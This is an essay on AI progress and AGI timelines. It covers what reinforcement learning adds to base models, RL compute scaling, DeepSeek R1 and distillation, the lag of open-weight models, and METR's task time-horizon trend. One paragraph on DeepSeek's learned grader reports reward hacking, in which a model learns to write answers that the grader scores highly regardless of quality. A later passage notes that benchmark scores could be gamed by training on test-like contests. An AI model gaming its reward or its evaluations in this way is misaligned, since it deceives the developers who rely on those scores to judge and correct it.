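Several 2026 experiments support the view that training mostly brings out abilities a model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examined 29 school problems that a small model got right only after training, and the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they started from, using eight attempts per problem. Much of the gain came from finishing before the token limit or from being right more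 often on problems the starting model sometimes solved. Problems the starting model always got wrong added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test set. Yang then rechecked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and that result held for about five of them.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, let a base model write its own answers but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens, which happened at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain on 120 AIME problems. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. The base model could evidently write most of each answer itself, but it couldn't make the right choices at those few positions. Making those choices may be a large part of what people mean by reasoning well.

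Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result. The ProRL study reported that it did. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe looked for an explanation in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), using an artificial task where they could check every step. They trained a small model from scratch to shorten strings of letters by fixed rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They then rewarded it for reducing a long string to a single target letter within a token limit. The harder problems needed more steps than the limit allowed if the model applied one rule at a time.

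The base model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts, but after long reinforcement learning it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules into shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a". These shortcuts became common only after thousands of training steps, so a shorter experiment would have missed them. Training the model to imitate its own successful answers produced faster improvement at first but then stalled, because the model also copied the invalid steps in those answers. The researchers got a similar result with an ordinary language model that had to simplify logic circuits. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), training in stages took a model from solving none of a family of artificial puzzles in 128 attempts to solving all of them.

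The two sets of results conflict less than their titles suggest. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both effects after training the same model on the same mathematics problems. Its coverage at 1,024 attempts fell on one year's AIME but rose from 34% to 51% on a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, yet 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy absent from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. They also proved that training can widen coverage by making rare strategies more common, without adding new ones. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly concludes that training sharpens what a model can already do and may add new abilities near the edge of its competence.

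Part of the dispute is over what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training improves simple skills until the model can chain them into solutions it could not previously produce. If a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time, it solves the problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises that rate to 95% per step, it solves the problem 60% of the time. Someone who counts one success in 1,000 as an ability would say the model has gained nothing new. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) treats success over many attempts as an imperfect measure of what a base model can do.

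For most work, the improvement from one success in 1,000 to 60% matters more than what it is called, because no checker can pick the one right answer out of the 1,000. The evidence for a ceiling also comes only from models much smaller than the leading ones. Epoch AI acknowledges that more reinforcement learning has let leading models do long software tasks that no amount of test-time compute had made possible before, largely because they can now use longer outputs productively. A ceiling set by the base model would still matter for forecasts, because raising it would require better pretraining.

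### What more training buys

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, meaning hours of work by one AI chip, to measure how results improve as reinforcement learning gets more computing. The share of problems a model solved followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B).

C is the amount of computing used, R₀ is the starting score and A is now the score at which the curve levels off. M is the amount of computing that gives half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. When B is 2, close to a value they fitted, 2M of computing gives 80% of the possible gain and 4M gives 94%.

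Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run of their recipe, ScaleRL, and it closely predicted the second half. Different recipes levelled off at different scores, and one fix to numerical precision raised the ceiling of an early version from 52% to 61%. A larger model beat the smaller one's final performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning. The ceiling therefore depends on the model and the recipe, and improving either can raise it. The predictions were mainly for new problems of the same kind as those used in training. When Cheng and colleagues extended their own curves to nearly twice the computing, the predictions held for mathematics but were less reliable for programming and planning.

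In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Toby Ord interprets the published charts more pessimistically. On OpenAI's o1 chart, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, about half the rise from the same increase in test-time compute. From this difference, Ord concludes that matching the benefit of 100 times as much test-time compute takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. The o3 chart fits this fairly well, with the score rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning.

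Epoch AI replies that this is a lot to conclude from a few points on charts with no numbers on their computing axes. It also notes that ScaleRL's curve rose more than twice as steeply as the curve for DeepSeek's algorithm, although at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning when it was such a small part of the total cost, so its early charts may make the method look worse than it is now.

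### One bit per attempt

Ord also has a theory of why this training should be inefficient, presented in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). In pretraining, a model can learn from every token, and Ord estimates that each provides up to 16 bits of information early on and about 3 bits for most of the training. In reinforcement learning, the model may write 10,000 tokens and then receive a single verdict of right or wrong, which conveys at most one bit.

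A verdict of success or failure carries a full bit of information only if both outcomes were equally likely, so it usually carries less. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, or 99% of the time, the average verdict carries about 0.08 bits. Ord estimates that when an agent writes a million tokens before anyone knows whether it succeeded, training yields about a millionth as much information per unit of computing as pretraining does.

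By this measure, the verdicts on R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers contained at most 5.3 million bits of information, or about two thirds of a megabyte. At 3 bits per token, a model gets that much from pretraining on roughly 14 novels. Yet R1-Zero's AIME score rose fivefold. Either a small amount of well-targeted information can improve a model greatly, or the base model already had most of the ability it needed, as Yue and colleagues would expect.

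Ord acknowledges that learning whether a model succeeded at a task is more useful than learning the wording of a hasty comment on a website, and that developers can give partial credit, which conveys more than one bit. His argument also doesn't by itself establish the one about slopes. A constant handicap, however large, moves a curve on a logarithmic chart to the right without making it flatter, so the returns would flatten only if the handicap grew during training. It may grow when attempts get longer, as R1-Zero's did, but outsiders can't tell from the o1 chart how much of the slope this explains.

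### A gain that companies could make only once

Even if this training method is inefficient, it has so far used little computing. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* points out that o1's gains over GPT-4o did not take much more training computing. Khatri and colleagues put DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero at 3.75% of pretraining computing, while an earlier outside estimate for R1 was about 20%, or $1 million. Companies could therefore increase this part of training a hundredfold before it had much effect on the total.

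The arithmetic changes once the two parts are similar in size. Suppose pretraining uses 100 units of computing:

| Reinforcement learning | Total | Increase in the total from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 1.09 times |
| 100 | 200 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5 times |

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* predicted in 2025 that companies would soon reach the lower rows of the table. OpenAI had used ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1 only months earlier. A few more tenfold increases would make this training as large as the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. Its growth would then have to slow to that of total training compute, about fourfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes around 20 months.

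This has now happened, at least roughly. A chart from xAI suggested that by July 2025 its Grok 4 model had used about as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. In its October 2026 update, 80,000 Hours estimates that reinforcement learning takes up more than half of training computing, though companies seldom publish the split. Todd concludes that computing for reinforcement learning can now grow only as fast as total training computing.

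In October 2025 Ord expected the consequences to show soon. He thought one more tenfold increase might bring another jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5, and that cheap progress from this source would then end. AI has since progressed faster in mathematics than even fairly optimistic people expected. In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but models had solved nearly all of the test's problems by September 2026.

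That shows that slower growth in one kind of computing need not mean slower progress overall, but it doesn't refute the arithmetic, since reinforcement learning wasn't the only thing that improved. Models also had more test-time compute and better training methods, and Todd reports that a much larger pretraining run is the leading explanation for the unusually strong results of Anthropic's Mythos model. But a trend line through 2024 and 2025 includes a period when companies could increase reinforcement learning far faster than their budgets grew, and anyone extending the line to 2030 needs something else to replace that boost.

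Epoch AI thinks a shortage of suitable problems could also limit training. Todd is less worried about data, because companies can train each new model on the previous model's checked solutions. This is harder for work where solutions are difficult to check.

### Work that nobody can check quickly

R1-Zero was an early test of how far training on problems with checkable answers carries over to other work. DeepSeek trained it on mathematics, programming and logic, and found that its performance was limited in writing and in answering general questions. DeepSeek added other kinds of training for R1 partly for this reason.

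Later results show some spillover from mathematics to physics. The 20 models in Yang's study had all trained on competition mathematics, and most had seen little or no physics. All 16 whose starting models had enough tokens to finish their answers became more reliable on physics problems, by about 3 percentage points on average. The effect is real but small. The subject requires choosing the right principle before doing any algebra, but physics problems with definite answers are still close to mathematics.

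Cheng and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, with less encouraging results. They trained two models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Adding programming problems improved performance on programming but not on every other task. The researchers' explanation is that training on mathematics makes a model more likely to use strategies that work there, even on other tasks, where those strategies may help or hurt.

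A model may also need to have seen a strategy before reinforcement learning can improve how it uses that strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) gave models examples of algebra problems solved by working forwards, working backwards, or a mixture of both. A model that had seen only one method mastered the problems suited to that method and made almost no progress on the others. The model that had seen both quickly learned which one to use for each problem. If this holds more generally, companies might have to collect their own examples of messy office work, which are scarce online.

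Ord expects the problem to grow. Pretraining on text about everything gave models skills that their developers had not planned, whereas reinforcement learning has historically produced specialized systems. Training a DeepMind system on one Atari game usually made it harder for the system to learn another. Ord therefore predicts that models will keep improving on the tasks companies choose but make fewer unexpected gains on others. o1's improvement at legal reasoning counts against a strong version of this prediction, but o1 was trained with very little reinforcement learning by today's standards.

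Instead of relying on spillover, companies can try to train models directly on messy work. Epoch AI thinks that much of the effort since o3 has gone into areas beyond mathematics and programming. One way to train on messy work would be to wait and see whether each project succeeds, but a month-long project yields only one result a month. Steve Newman, quoted by Ord, calls this "a slow way to make progress". Todd suggests having an AI model grade the work immediately, but he offers no experiment in which such grades taught a model to produce better strategies.

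For general questions, DeepSeek used a grader trained on 66,000 pairs of answers that an earlier DeepSeek model had compared. Training with this grader for too long led to reward hacking, in which the model learns to write answers that the grader scores highly, whether or not they are good. DeepSeek therefore included these grades only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final stage. It avoided trained graders altogether for mathematics and programming for the same reason.

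That was in January 2025, and graders have probably improved along with the models they are built from. But a grader that can pick the best of 1,000 finished answers, as OpenAI's did on the AIME, may still be unreliable for training. Those answers were attempts to solve the problem, whereas training changes a model in whatever direction raises its score. Over thousands of steps, the model is likely to learn to produce answers that the grader wrongly scores highly. In mathematics, developers can catch these errors with an answer key, but they might not discover that a business plan was graded wrongly until somebody had tried to run the business.

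## What the open release of reasoning models showed and changed

Outsiders could run many of those training experiments only because companies had published models for them to retrain. Alibaba released an open-weight reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, in November 2024, but did not say how it had trained the model. In January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of R1, R1-Zero and six smaller models trained to imitate R1, and described the method in a paper.

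In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and at fixing real software bugs. It scored somewhat lower on PhD-level science questions (71.5% against 75.7%) and much lower on recalling obscure facts (30.1% against 47.0%). DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from China. Within about a week of its release, and after an adjustment for the style of answers, R1 tied for first place with o1 and a Google model on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers.

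DeepSeek released R1's weights but not its training data, so nobody else could rebuild the model exactly. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes such open-weight models from open-source ones, whose developers also publish the data and code.

### What others could reproduce

The style of reasoning was the easiest part to copy. In the same month, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025, *s1*) copied it with 1,000 examples. They collected 59,029 questions and had a Google model, Gemini Flash Thinking, write out its reasoning and answers. They dropped questions that smaller models could solve and picked 1,000 from 50 subject areas, favouring those with longer reasoning. Training an existing Alibaba model to imitate these examples took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 26.7% to 50.0%.

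Only 53.6% of the 1,000 training examples had correct answers, and training on all 59,000 did not substantially improve results. The model can't have learned much mathematics from so few examples, nearly half of them wrong. It more likely learned to use what it already knew, which fits the evidence that reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing abilities.

The examples used to train s1 came from Gemini, although people often describe the model as a cheap copy of R1. A week later, the same team had R1 write new reasoning for the same 1,000 questions and repeated the training. The resulting model, s1.1, scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 26.7% for the original. Because the questions and training procedure were the same, the improvement is unusually direct evidence of what outsiders gained from R1.

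Other groups built larger collections, which Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) reviewed that spring in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*. All the models below started from versions of the same 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model.

| Model | Examples it imitated | Score on the 2024 AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 26.7% |
| s1 | 1,000 from Gemini | 50.0% |
| s1.1 | 1,000 from R1 | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek's own small model | 800,000 from R1 | 72.6% |
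| Light-R1 | about 79,000 from R1 | 73.0% |

Small score differences mean little here because each of the test's 30 questions is worth 3.3 percentage points, and DeepSeek's small model scored only 58.3% when another group tested it. But outsiders clearly came close to that model within about three months.

Muennighoff and colleagues also tried to reproduce o1's improvement with longer thinking. Whenever their model, s1, was about to finish, their program added the word "Wait" to make it continue. This raised s1's score from 15 right answers to 17, and then the gains stopped. s1.1 didn't improve on either year's AIME when the program added "Wait". *It's Not That Simple* (Wu, 2025) found that most of the apparent improvement with longer thinking came from comparing against runs that the researchers had cut short. Models trained by reinforcement learning, by contrast, can exceed their earlier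 best when they think for longer.

Repeating the reinforcement learning itself was harder. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) reports that the best open replication of R1-Zero's method by April 2025, a model with 7 billion parameters, scored 43.3% on the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek's model of the same size, trained only to imitate R1, scored 55.5%. The method worked for other groups, but for a small model, imitating a stronger one gave better results.

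### What the cost figures covered

*DeepSeek-R1* puts the cost of training at $294,000. R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips, and R1 took another 80 hours. Including the preparation of examples, the total was 147,000 chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at a rental rate of $2 each. The $294,000 is less than a third of the $1 million that 80,000 Hours gives for R1's reinforcement learning.

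The $294,000 excludes staff salaries, trial runs on a smaller model, and the pretraining of the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 14.8 trillion tokens. If Khatri and colleagues' figure of 3.75% for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning also holds for chip-hours, pretraining cost about $5.4 million at the same rental price per chip-hour. A company without a base model would have needed to spend that much as well, plus the cost of any failed experiments.

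Share prices of Western AI companies crashed after DeepSeek's releases, because many people saw V3 as a revolution in efficiency. Todd argues that its efficiency was roughly on trend. The computing power needed for a given level of performance had been falling tenfold every two years, and V3, released almost two years after GPT-4, was about ten times as efficient.

Data from Epoch AI support this. V3 used about a sixth of the computing estimated for GPT-4 and scored somewhat higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Over the 21 months between the two models, the trend predicts a 7.5-fold reduction in the computing needed for equal performance. Anyone already counting on the trend therefore had little reason to expect AGI sooner because of V3's price, though it was news that a Chinese company could keep up with the trend.

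### How far behind open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. It compares each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. R1 was 130 days behind when it came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026.

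A figure from the day an open model is released understates the typical lag, because the gap grows until the next open model arrives. By 3 December Kimi was 93 days behind and still the best open-weight model. Epoch AI instead averages the lag over every day from January to late May 2026 and finds an average of four months. It counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed one was clearly better. Requiring a higher score raises the average to six months.

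Even six months may understate how far open models trail closed ones, because developers can tune their models to public tests and closed companies sometimes keep their best models to themselves. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on those with secret questions. For hacking skills, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate a lag of six to seven months.

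It is less clear whether the gap is growing. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. In the comparison of 17 tests, the gap was also smallest around R1's release and has been wider since. But *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses an Artificial Analysis index, finds that the gap shrank from almost ten months for V3 in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months in 2026. Part of the conflict comes from the starting point, since V3 was not a reasoning model and R1 followed it by only a month. Open models seem to catch up steadily if the trend starts at V3, but not if it starts at R1.

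### Copying and chips

Distillation helps open developers stay close to closed ones. In s1, training on just 1,000 examples from a closed Google model nearly doubled another model's AIME score. Distillation can also happen unintentionally. DeepSeek reports that the web pages it used to pretrain V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not add such answers on purpose.

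Computing estimates also suggest that open developers get some help from distillation. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5, and scored almost as well on Epoch AI's index with about an eleventh of the estimated training computing. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, that explains a factor of about 1.7 of this elevenfold difference. Distillation could account for some of the rest, but so could good engineering, tuning to public tests, or an error in the GPT-5 estimate, which Epoch AI labels speculative.

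Imitation alone seems to bring a model close to its teacher but not past it. s1 scored slightly below Gemini on the AIME even with the "Wait" trick, and DeepSeek's small models stayed below R1. To surpass the teacher, a developer has to do its own reinforcement learning and experiments, which take chips. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in a later issue of *The Epoch Brief*. This gap probably limits Chinese companies' ability to take the lead more than their ability to follow.

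Access to chips can't fully explain the gap, though. The best American open-weight model in December 2026 was Amazon's Ergo, and Raschka puts it 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Moonshot's Kimi, even though Amazon has far better access to chips than Moonshot. The gap also depends on which companies choose to release their best models openly.

### Whether openness brings AGI closer

The leading models are closed, so open models that catch up with them change the date of the first AGI only if they also overtake them or affect the work of the leading developers.

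R1's most obvious effect was to show that a simple recipe works. Muennighoff and colleagues describe earlier attempts to copy o1 that used elaborate search methods or several cooperating models, and none had openly reproduced o1's clear improvement with more thinking. After R1, outsiders could stop looking for a secret technique. But OpenAI had already announced o3, and Google and Alibaba had reasoning models of their own, so the companies most likely to build AGI first did not need R1 to learn that the approach worked. R1 gave forecasters a good reason to move their dates closer by showing that there were fewer obstacles than they might have thought, rather than by removing one.

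There is also good evidence that openness lets more people experiment. A university group with 16 chips could contribute, and outside researchers have since tested in detail what reinforcement learning teaches. Some of this work could also help the leading companies, which can use Khatri and colleagues' recipe for free. But that study took nearly three times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek reported for R1, so some important experiments still take a lot of computing, even with open weights. Closed companies rarely say which published ideas they use, so outsiders can't tell how much time those ideas save them.

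Competition has clearly increased. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, reports in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that by September 2026 the four best models on one Artificial Analysis index were closed and the next four were open. The best open model cost 60% as much as the leader. The claim that this pressure made the leading developers move faster is plausible but harder to show, and it rests mostly on argument. OpenAI released o3-mini in the same month as R1, but it was already moving quickly, having reported results for the full o3 the previous December.

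Cheap open models could also delay AGI. If customers can soon get nearly the same ability for much less, the leading companies may not earn back what they spend on training, and investors may stop paying for larger models. The crash in share prices in early 2025 suggests that some investors feared something like this. But the spending continued. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. One explanation, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, is that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, and many people will pay for that.

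Investment might have grown even faster without open competitors, but nobody has measured this, so it remains only an argument. The argument would become stronger if progress slowed. Open models would then catch up, the leading developers would have less of an advantage to charge extra for, and the resulting fall in investment could slow progress further.

Openness may also make a coordinated slowdown harder. Nobody can recall published weights, and developers in many countries can build on them. Some open models are already dangerous. In a test by Epoch AI, the open-weight GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Mozilla reports that the US government considered banning open weights in 2026 but decided against it. That decision doesn't show that open models have stopped governments from agreeing on a slowdown.

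How much open developers would weaken an agreement depends on why they are close behind the leading closed companies. Suppose those companies paused for a year and open developers did not. If open developers can keep up their pace without help, then judging by Epoch AI's figures, they would match the paused models in four to six months and then pass them. If they depend on copying the leaders, they would slow down as they ran out of better models to learn from, and the pause would delay AGI by much more.

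## Measurements of how long a task AI can complete

Test scores are useful for ranking models, but nobody can convert a score of 74% on the AIME into a date for AGI, and models now reach the top of many tests within a year or two. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has tried to measure AI ability in a unit everybody understands, the time a task takes a person. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, then works out the task length at which a model fails half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. METR's chart of time horizons against release dates is now one of the main pieces of evidence for AGI before 2030.

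### Timing people and fitting a curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. The measurement goes like this:

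1. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempt the tasks, with the same tools as the model but no help from AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow person less weight than an ordinary average would.
2. An AI agent makes about eight attempts at each task, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. For each model, METR fits a curve of the chance of success against the logarithm of the task's length.
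4. The 50% and 80% horizons are the lengths at which the curve crosses those two levels.

The curve is logistic, meaning that it falls in an S shape from nearly 100% on very short tasks to nearly zero on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, and h and β are fitted to each model. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. Setting p to 80% gives the 80% horizon, t = h / 4^(1/β). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which makes β roughly 1. By the same curve, it should complete about one in nine eight-hour tasks.

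The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, though people often take it for the time an AI can work on its own. Agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. An AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean it has a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

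### From minutes to a working week

Between 2019 and early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months (212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249). The 80% horizon was around five times shorter but grew at almost exactly the same rate. Kwa and colleagues found that in 12 of 31 failed attempts, a version of GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. Much of the progress seems to have come from agents noticing mistakes and trying something else.

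The newest models in that study were already above the trend line. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) revised the measurements using 228 tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. With the old tasks, the figures were 165 and 109 days, so some of the speed-up came from changing the tasks. The revision cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The pace also depends on the months measured. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at 185 days for 2024 and 135 for the first part of 2025. Four months is a fair round figure for the whole period since 2024, and 80,000 Hours uses it.

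These estimates from METR's second set of tasks show how the uncertainty has grown along with the horizons:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
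| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR and doesn't take the 12 hours literally. To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. The set had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few failures, a couple of tasks can change the estimate by hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

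METR tried to raise this ceiling with much longer and more open-ended tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the news site The Information and reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, presumably at the 50% level, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. But timing people on longer tasks is expensive. METR has paid its testers $50 to $100 an hour, so one attempt at a month-long task would cost between $8,000 and $17,000 before bonuses, and the person might fail. By the time several people had finished, developers would probably have released better models.

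The faster pace began around when companies started using reinforcement learning to train reasoning models. Kwa and colleagues warned that this might be a one-time boost, and *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing. 80,000 Hours estimates that it already does, but the November figures show no slowdown yet.

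### Extending the line to a month

Kwa and colleagues chose one working month, or 167 hours, as the task length to forecast. New employees often start to be useful after about a month, so an AI that could complete tasks of that length might be able to learn how a company works, as a person does.

80,000 Hours puts the 80% horizon at three hours in September 2026. The number of doublings from there to a month is

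log2(167 / 3) ≈ 5.8.

At four months per doubling, that would take 23 months, until about August 2028. At the older rate of seven months, it would take 41 months, until early 2030. The 50% horizon would reach a month much sooner, in spring 2027, starting from a 40-hour week in September 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months. The original study's central estimate for that milestone was late 2029.

An error in the current horizon matters less than an error in the doubling time. If the true 80% horizon were 18 minutes instead of three hours, AI would need 3.3 more doublings to reach month-long tasks, which would move the date to autumn 2029 if each doubling takes four months. If the three-hour figure is right but each doubling takes eight months, the date would be mid-2030. With both errors, it would be late 2032.

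Growth may also not stay exponential. An AI that could do everything human experts can do, however long it took them, would have an infinite horizon, so Kwa and colleagues point out that the trend must eventually become faster than exponential if anyone builds AGI. Some people expect this speed-up soon, because they think a model able to do month-long tasks will have most of the skills for year-long ones. An exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time. METR also rejects a curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. But the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so it isn't possible to tell from the measurements so far whether growth will level off at a week, at a year or not at all.

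A more basic objection is that a doubling of task length may not always represent the same amount of progress. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps like a thermometer's. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a clear example in METR's data. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which models solved it, then compared that with the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time outside that range. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

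The best models crossed most of that easy stretch during 2024, which may explain part of the apparent acceleration. It can't explain the later growth, which was all above that stretch. Task length rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 40 hours in September 2026. That is 5.3 doublings in 19 months, or one every 3.6 months. The two measurements used different sets of tasks, so the match with the reported doubling time is partly luck. Still, Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential.

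### How far to trust the human times

The chart depends on how long people took to complete each task, which METR often had to estimate. In the 228-task set, 29% of the lengths are expert estimates instead of measured times. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the tasks that matter most for the newest models are the least well measured.

Witkin also argues in *Against the METR graph* that the times METR measured for people are unreliable. METR found most of its testers through its staff's professional contacts, and each task had about three successful attempts. METR paid by the hour, with a speed bonus only for the fastest person on each task, so most people had reason to work slowly. They were also unfamiliar with the tasks. On tasks lasting five to 15 minutes, they spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or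 working out how to submit an answer. When METR's own engineers and its testers fixed the same faults in METR's software, the engineers were five to 18 times as fast. The testers' slowness makes tasks look longer than they would be for an expert, and so makes the models look more capable.

Other errors make the measured horizons too short. METR times tasks using only people's successful attempts, so a task that defeats most people can appear short if one person completes it quickly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR also put limited effort into improving the models' performance. In the original study, more than 80% of the models' successful attempts cost less than a tenth of what an engineer would have earned for the same task, so the models could have used much more test-time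 compute and still cost less than an engineer.

The usual defence is that such errors shift the trend line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler tested this by carrying the uncertainty about human times through the calculation. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Witkin replies that the errors may not be consistent. An expert can't be much quicker than anyone else at a one-minute task but might be far quicker at a ten-hour one. In that case, the scale exaggerates the length of long tasks more than short ones, and the true growth is slower.

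METR's estimates rose nearly 700-fold in 42 months, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra, or one doubling every four and a half months. A rough limit on the error is 18-fold, the largest gap METR found with its own engineers. If METR overstates the long tasks by that much but has the short ones right, the increase would be 38-fold, or one doubling every eight months. That would move the month-long milestone well past 2030. But progress would still be exponential and fast, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that nobody can learn anything from the graph.

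Models might also do well because they have seen the answers. Witkin could identify 35 groups of tasks in METR's study that came from HCAST, the set that supplied most tasks longer than a minute, and 11 of those groups had solutions online. *How to game the METR plot* adds that few tasks last several hours and many of those are cybersecurity contests, so a company could raise its score by training on such contests. Neither problem should affect a well-made new set of tasks, so it matters that the trend continued in November's set. Kwa and colleagues found even faster growth on a separate collection of real software faults, though they suspect that poor estimates of how long humans take to fix them exaggerated the growth.

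### Reliability and messier work

A 50% success rate may be enough for work that a program can check, but other work needs much higher reliability. If β is 1, the curve gives a 99% horizon 99 times shorter than the 50% one, or about 36 seconds for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need far more tasks, and a few faulty ones would ruin the result. METR expects 99% horizons to grow at the same rate as the others. If they do, reaching 99% reliability instead of 80% on month-long tasks would take another 4.6 doublings and delay the milestone from August 2028 to early 2030. This estimate is a guess, because nobody has measured that part of the curve.

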